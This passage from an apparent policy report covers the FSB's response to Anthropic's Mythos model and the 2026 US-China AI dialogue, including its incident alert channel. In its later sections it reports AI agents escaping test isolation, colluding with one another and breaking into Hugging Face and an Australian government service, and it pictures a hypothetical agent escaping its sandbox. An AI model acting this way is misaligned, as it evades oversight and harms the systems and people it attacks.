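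FSB representatives discussed the model that week, during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, leads the FSB's committee on risks to the financial system. He said the board would share what its members knew "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Members outside the United States worried that their banks were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

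In May Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB. Citing the Financial Times, Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 18 May that the company was "set to" explain Mythos to leading finance ministries and central banks on the board. An FSB spokesperson welcomed engagement with Anthropic but did not confirm a date.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the briefing took place. The obvious occasion was the Financial Stability Board's Plenary in London on 1 June. Its statement on the meeting records concern about powerful frontier models but does not mention a presentation by Anthropic or list the attendees, so it is also unknown whether Chinese officials heard from the company. China has three seats in the Plenary, so its officials could have attended a briefing for all members, but "leading" finance ministries and central banks could also mean a smaller group.

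The question matters because, at a full briefing, an American company would have discussed with Chinese officials a model that no Chinese institution could use. If the briefing happened, it gave China closer contact on frontier AI than the network of AI safety institutes has offered, but a plan to hold it is not enough evidence to count it as a case of cooperation.

### Twelve practices for banks

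The FSB's longer piece of work on AI responded to a request from the United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, for advice on how financial institutions should adopt AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chaired the committee responsible, and Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the group that worked on AI. The FSB published the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 10 June 2026.

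It contains 12 practices. Four concern how the whole institution is run, such as making a bank's board responsible for its overall approach to AI. Six cover a particular use of AI, from the first risk assessment through testing and human oversight. The last two deal with cyberattacks and with outside suppliers. For example, a bank should include AI-enabled attacks in its emergency exercises and plan for the loss of a supplier.

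The US government provided an example of that last risk two days later. A bank in Toronto that had started using Fable 5 to check its software would have lost the model without warning on the evening of 12 June, even though the bank had done nothing wrong and the supplier's computers were working. Fable 5 was three days old, so few banks can have depended on it. But a bank that follows the FSB's advice now has to consider that an American official could cut off its access to a supplier overnight.

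The practices are even less binding than the Basel standards. The FSB wrote that it did not intend them as an international standard, and members did not promise to put them into law. They are general enough that Chinese and American regulators can both accept them without giving up much. When it published the draft, the FSB also acknowledged that it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help. So the agreement, although reached during the Mythos episode, mostly concerned other issues, such as banks using AI to judge loan applications.

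The FSB published the final version on 15 October. It described the practices as a practical toolbox and promised to revise them as the technology changes, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). American officials started the work and led it throughout, while the US Commerce Department imposed and then lifted the order on Anthropic.

### What a regulator can do without the model

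The FSB can tell banks to keep backups without having Mythos, but it would need the model, or help from someone who has it, to judge how urgent the danger is. The 83 percent success rate came from Anthropic's own tests, and most finance ministries have no institute like Britain's that could check it. The board also can't find out which banks' systems are most exposed.

Access matters at different points in the life of a software flaw. Suppose a Glasswing partner uses Mythos to find a flaw in payment software that banks in New York, Mumbai and Shanghai all use.

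1. The partner tells the company that makes the software, in private.
2. The company writes a repair and sends it to all its customers.
3. Attackers compare the repaired software with the old version, and the difference shows them where the flaw was.
4. Any bank that has not yet installed the repair is open to attack.

If the New York bank is the partner, it has known about the flaw since step 1 and can protect itself early. The banks in Mumbai and Shanghai learn of it at step 2, at about the same time as the attackers. This disadvantage worried FSB members in April.

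The FSB can help with step 4 by warning supervisors that many repairs are coming and encouraging banks to test them quickly. Its members said in June that rushed repairs might add to the problems, since a bad repair can stop a payment system as effectively as an attack.

The FSB can do almost nothing about step 1. A list of unrepaired flaws would show every member how to break into other members' banks. The Americans would not want the Chinese to have it, and the Chinese would presumably feel the same about flaws in their own systems. The FSB can only circulate to its whole membership what rivals can safely read. That includes general warnings and recovery plans, much as it includes capital rules, but not specific flaws. The revised version of realism predicts this division well. It doesn't rule out sharing flaws among allies, and banks in Japan got access to Mythos while banks in China did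 not.

### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central-bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, asking governments for more than better defences at banks. His two-page letter, dated 28 August and published on 31 August, also covers government debt and high share prices.

Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so damage confidence in the whole financial system. He said the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). He wanted banks to repair flaws faster and be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, after a serious attack (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). He also wanted the technology companies that many banks share to be more resilient.

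He went further in his request to governments, calling for steps to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" as a priority, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). Whether a model is safe to release is a question for AI policy, and it matters to others besides banks.

Bailey's language also differed from the Commerce Department's. He named no adversary and asked for precautions in every country, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk talk. The department had invoked national security and shut out foreigners. Bailey and the department were responding to models from the same company in the same summer, so the technology alone did not determine either response. This gives some support to the framing explanation, although the two institutions have different jobs and would probably have disagreed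 about many other things.

The letter went to finance ministers and central bankers, including those of the United States and China, which gives finance a reach that the network of AI safety institutes lacks. But the officials who received it are not necessarily the ones who decide. The FSB was also more cautious in its press release than its chairman was, promising only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026)).

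The board has since kept to that mandate. When the Plenary met in Basel on 16 and 17 November, members agreed that advanced models had raised the risks to the financial system, and they made AI a priority for 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, they discussed further work on keeping financial services running, on AI-related fraud and on whether to update the FSB's earlier publications. They also worried that companies had borrowed heavily to invest in AI and might be unable to repay if revenues disappointed. Work on these subjects would not require anyone to delay or restrict a model.

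According to a note to the November statement, members use different terms for AI, including "super intelligence". Guo and Zhang would see this as a warning. But the FSB could evidently discuss what an attack would do to a bank without a common term for AI, because its members already agree on what a working payment system is.

Supervisors can compare notes on damage to banks without settling who may build which model. This shared focus is the main advantage finance offers, but it also makes finance only a partial route to cooperation on AI. If a Chinese and an American bank suffer the same kind of attack, their supervisors have a channel for discussing it, and over time those discussions might produce a common format for reporting AI incidents. Functionalists would expect this cooperation to spread to other areas, but it hasn't yet spread to the models.

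US officials on the FSB are also better placed than Chinese officials to carry it further. The US Treasury has a seat on the board and, under the executive order of June 2026, a leading role in the voluntary testing of powerful models, so it could act on an idea from the board. China's representatives come from its finance ministry, central bank and banking regulator. They can tell a bank to repair its software, but other agencies supervise the companies that build China's models. An agreement on releasing models would have to include those agencies, which have no seat on the FSB.

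## The US-China AI dialogue of 2024 to 2026

Direct talks between governments can include the agencies that have no seat on the FSB. American and Chinese officials held such talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their presidents did not agree on a standing dialogue until September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is in charge for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, and both also negotiate over tariffs.

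### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi had agreed on the Geneva meeting the previous November, in California. It achieved little. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The meeting was supposed to focus on military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade.

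This explanation may reverse cause and effect. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. If Beijing came to make that complaint, diplomats were the right people to send, and engineers would probably have brought the same instructions. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments had negotiated over when and how to announce the policy, but each already had its own reasons to follow it. The statement required them to give up very little, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles.

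President Trump returned to office two months later and began a tariff war with China. He and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed on a truce, but they announced no AI talks.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. A Chinese think tank asked for access to the model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

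Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks later. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep these models away from "nonstate actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not confirm that it would address the danger Bessent had named.

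Four months passed before the first round. On 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the round was only weeks away. The spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

On 20 September Bessent and He met at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, one of the companies with early access to Mythos. Bessent called the talks on trade and AI successful (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described them as the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and the first to include a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the same round covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

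Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed to establish the dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, places AI seventh of eight.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' September statements one after the other. The statements are nearly identical, but the accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more.

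| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says "AI" and mentions no agreement on a word |
| Subject | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added model testing and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
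| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major decisions | Xi said AI must always stay under human control; the military is not mentioned |
| Limits on AI (Shenzhen) | Both leaders want minimum guardrails | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Most researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The Chinese government has avoided arguing over the word. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on Shenzhen translates "super intelligence" literally in Trump's remarks and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's.

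The two governments' use of different words is harmless while they are only arranging meetings, but it could matter once they write down what counts as an incident. An official who took "SI incident" literally might not report an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers. Guo and Zhang warned about this sort of problem, although here the governments know that their words differ and can agree on a definition.

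The disagreement about military use is more serious. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own targets in a battle already under way would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

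Xinhua's report records only Xi's general remark about human control, so it supports neither version. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it.

On 19 November, Trump described the guardrails to NBC and said the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

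### The exchange due in November

The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix took him to mean that American officials would make the subject a focus of their consultations with China during the summit (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). A week later the governments still had not given a date.

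The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drug control, which left no time to compare testing methods. He Lifeng attended, and Bessent had travelled to China with Trump, so the two could have talked separately without announcing it. The governments might also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

Still, the silence is some evidence that no formal round took place, because China did announce a comparable meeting on trade. On 19 November its commerce ministry said that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met for the first time on 13 November, by video (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The board and the AI dialogue both grew out of the May summit. By late November the board also had plans for a working group on agriculture, while the AI dialogue had no published agenda and no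 list of members.

### How an alert would have to work

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. Some have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent one Saturday night. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the computers of an American power company.

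1. The Chinese company has to notice.
2. It has to tell its government.
3. An official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. An office in Beijing has to reach an office in Washington where somebody is on duty.
5. The Americans have to decide whether they believe the message.
6. Both governments have to act on it, for example by shutting down the agent and holding back from retaliation.

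The September agreement covers step 4, but only in outline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side must do after an alert.

The process can fail at the second step, because a government can't promptly warn another about an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, even though Australia is an American ally.

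The threshold in step 3 is hard to set. If it is too low, officials will exchange so many alerts about minor failures that they may overlook a serious one. If it is too high, a company or ministry can excuse not reporting an incident by deciding that it falls just below the threshold. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries most about the lack of shared criteria, which he argues could lead one side to mistake a technical accident for an attack.

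Washington and Moscow also set up their hotline before agreeing on such rules. The line opened in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but the two governments did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each also promised to try to make the weapon harmless if it was its own. Two months without rules is short by comparison. But officials in 1971 could describe the event they feared in one sentence, which is much harder to do for AI.

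China has also refused to use a crisis line. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. The governments agreed in September 2026 to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They have not said which channel they would use if nobody knew whether a company or an army was behind an intrusion.

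### Would anyone believe the message?

Even a well-staffed channel would carry messages that might be lies, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could report it as a runaway agent. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose American officials think, before any message arrives, that there is a 10 percent chance the intrusion was an accident. They expect China to send an alert after 90 percent of real accidents, and also to send a false one after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance that the intrusion was an accident, once an alert has arrived, is

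(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.33

The alert triples the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident, but they still think an attack is twice as likely. If they expected false alerts after only 1 percent of attacks, the same alert would raise their estimate to about 91 percent.

China could make its alert more believable by sending evidence, such as the agent's logs or the address of the server it ran on. The Americans could then block that address and watch the intrusion stop. An address would also reveal much less than logs, which might show how the model works or how the company tests it. The governments could agree in advance on a short list of such details, a modest and fairly separate task for technical staff.

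Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting in roughly this way, with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even these. Each honest alert about a small incident would give the other side a reason to believe the next one, but the first alerts have to come from governments that do not yet trust each other.

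### Why finance and trade officials lead

Officials could hold the AI talks through the existing trade consultations. By September 2026 the two teams had held eight rounds and knew each other, and Bessent and He could both speak for their presidents.

Bessent and He Lifeng also have some authority over AI. Bessent's comes from the Treasury's role in testing powerful models. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, so he outranks the ministers who supervise China's AI companies.

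Neither man is an expert on AI, and the two sides could again choose the wrong delegates. In July there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the party's seven most senior leaders. MacCarthy and Schonander feared that this would make the first meeting more political than technical. They advised Washington to match China's delegates in rank and also send qualified specialists from the main agencies. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom they quote, wanted people with experience of cyber operations, intelligence and AI laboratories to attend. Neither side has published a full list of who discussed AI in New York.

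The larger concern is that the officials who handle the AI talks also bargain over the two countries' other disputes. Bessent's department runs the dollar sanctions, and He Lifeng's team negotiates over rare earths. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and before then either government could show displeasure by postponing the AI talks as easily as by postponing a soybean purchase. Bank supervisors in Basel cannot bargain this way because they don't control tariffs or sanctions.

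Removing the trade officials might not help much, though. The 2024 talks in Geneva turned to trade without the help of tariff negotiators. China objects to the chip controls no matter who attends, so it is more useful to ask whether the AI talks continue when that dispute gets worse.

The week of the Shenzhen meeting was a small test of whether disputes over AI would disrupt the summit. On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met. The same Monday, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries would affect the summit. The spokeswoman criticized "small circles" that shut others out but did not threaten the meeting (China News Service). The leaders met on schedule, and both sides spoke warmly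 about the meeting afterwards.

The AI talks survived an American move that China disliked, at least in that the leaders still discussed AI. They survived because both leaders had reasons to want a productive summit, not because anyone had insulated the talks. Xi was hosting and wanted the summit to go well, while Trump had lost both houses of Congress two weeks earlier and wanted China to buy more from American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chips. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test for the talks.

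The US Commerce Department, not the Treasury, writes the chip rules. Bessent can therefore discuss AI safety without being the official who has just tightened them, but he also cannot promise China that no further rule is coming. He had publicly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, though he played this down after Shenzhen.

### Three designs for the talks

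American specialists disagree about what the dialogue should do. MacCarthy and Schonander want the least ambitious version. In their plan, experts from the two governments would meet regularly to compare how they identify, test for and reduce a few dangers. Their initial list contains cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

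Under the proposal, neither side would give anything up in return for a concession. The term "parallel" for this approach comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the proposed model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights.

Triolo thinks the dialogue could also become a "crisis management mechanism". The governments would define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and the use of models by third parties. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

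Each plan suits a different kind of problem. Suppose a country that spends an extra month on testing loses 2 units from the delay but avoids 3 units of harm. It gains 1 unit whatever its rival does, so parallel action works, and exchanging methods may reduce the delay.

Suppose a country loses 5 units by delaying a dangerous model, and each delay spares both countries 3 units of harm. A country that delays alone loses 2 units overall. If both delay, each avoids 6 units of harm and loses 5, for a gain of 1. But each does better still if only its rival delays, because it then gains 3 and loses nothing. Parallel action fails in this case, so the two countries need a bargain like McGuire's, and each needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

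MacCarthy and Schonander are right that the second kind of agreement is not achievable for now. The governments have barely begun to talk, and the tools for checking such a promise are still at the research stage. McGuire's wording also suggests that China would give up more than the United States, which Grieco would expect China to refuse. But MacCarthy and Schonander's plan leaves out the most dangerous problems if those turn out to be the ones that neither country will deal with alone. They accept that red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the talks have built some trust.

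MacCarthy and Schonander's plan also conflicts with the purpose Bessent gave in May. He wanted to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, but anyone can download most Chinese models. The plan would let the two sides work on making such models safer, though MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. It would not let Washington press China to restrict publication of the models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. This is a sensible way to keep the talks going, but the talks could succeed on these terms and still do little to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors.

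There is more agreement about chips. McGuire wants tighter export controls and thinks they can coexist with safety talks, as long as the talks do not cover them. So far China has accepted this separation in practice. It agreed to the dialogue in September without an announced concession on chips, and it kept talking in November after a new restriction. It might ask for more if the talks began to limit what its companies could build.

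By late November the governments had drawn on two of the three plans. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's design, and the incident channel is part of Triolo's plan, without its red lines. Neither government has published anything that would limit a model in either country.

MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the dialogue growing into a transgovernmental network with more countries but without any power to regulate. But when a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China valued it but regarded the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more allies at the UN than it would have in a network modelled on Western regulators.

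### Did fear of AI bring the two sides together?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

These incidents may help to explain the incident channel, but not the decision to hold talks, which Trump and Xi had already made in May. That month Bessent spoke of people getting hold of dangerous models. By November he spoke of alerts about serious incidents, which also covers models that cause harm without anyone intending it. But Triolo had suggested a crisis mechanism by mid-July, before METR published its findings, so the idea did not depend on those findings.

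The Mythos announcement is a more plausible explanation for the talks. When Trump and Xi met in October 2025, relations were already improving, but they announced no AI talks. When they met in May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, they agreed to hold them. This is a single comparison, and many other things changed between the meetings, but it suggests that improving relations alone were not enough and that alarm about cyberattacks gave the governments something to discuss. The alarm was about how people could misuse AI, which is a more familiar fear than losing control of it.

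Official Chinese writing has since gone further. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

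The essay makes the kind of humanity-level claim that Sears thought great powers rarely accept. It came too late to have caused the agreements of May and September. Party members read *Qiushi* partly to learn which views the leadership approves of, so the essay may make it easier for Chinese officials to take the danger seriously in future talks. It also suits China's diplomacy, since a threat to everyone strengthens the case for the UN and for the new organization in Shanghai. The government may still believe the warning, but no public evidence shows how far it has changed China's policy toward its own developers.

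Trump has given no sign of sharing the fear. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's concern is partly about China itself. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.
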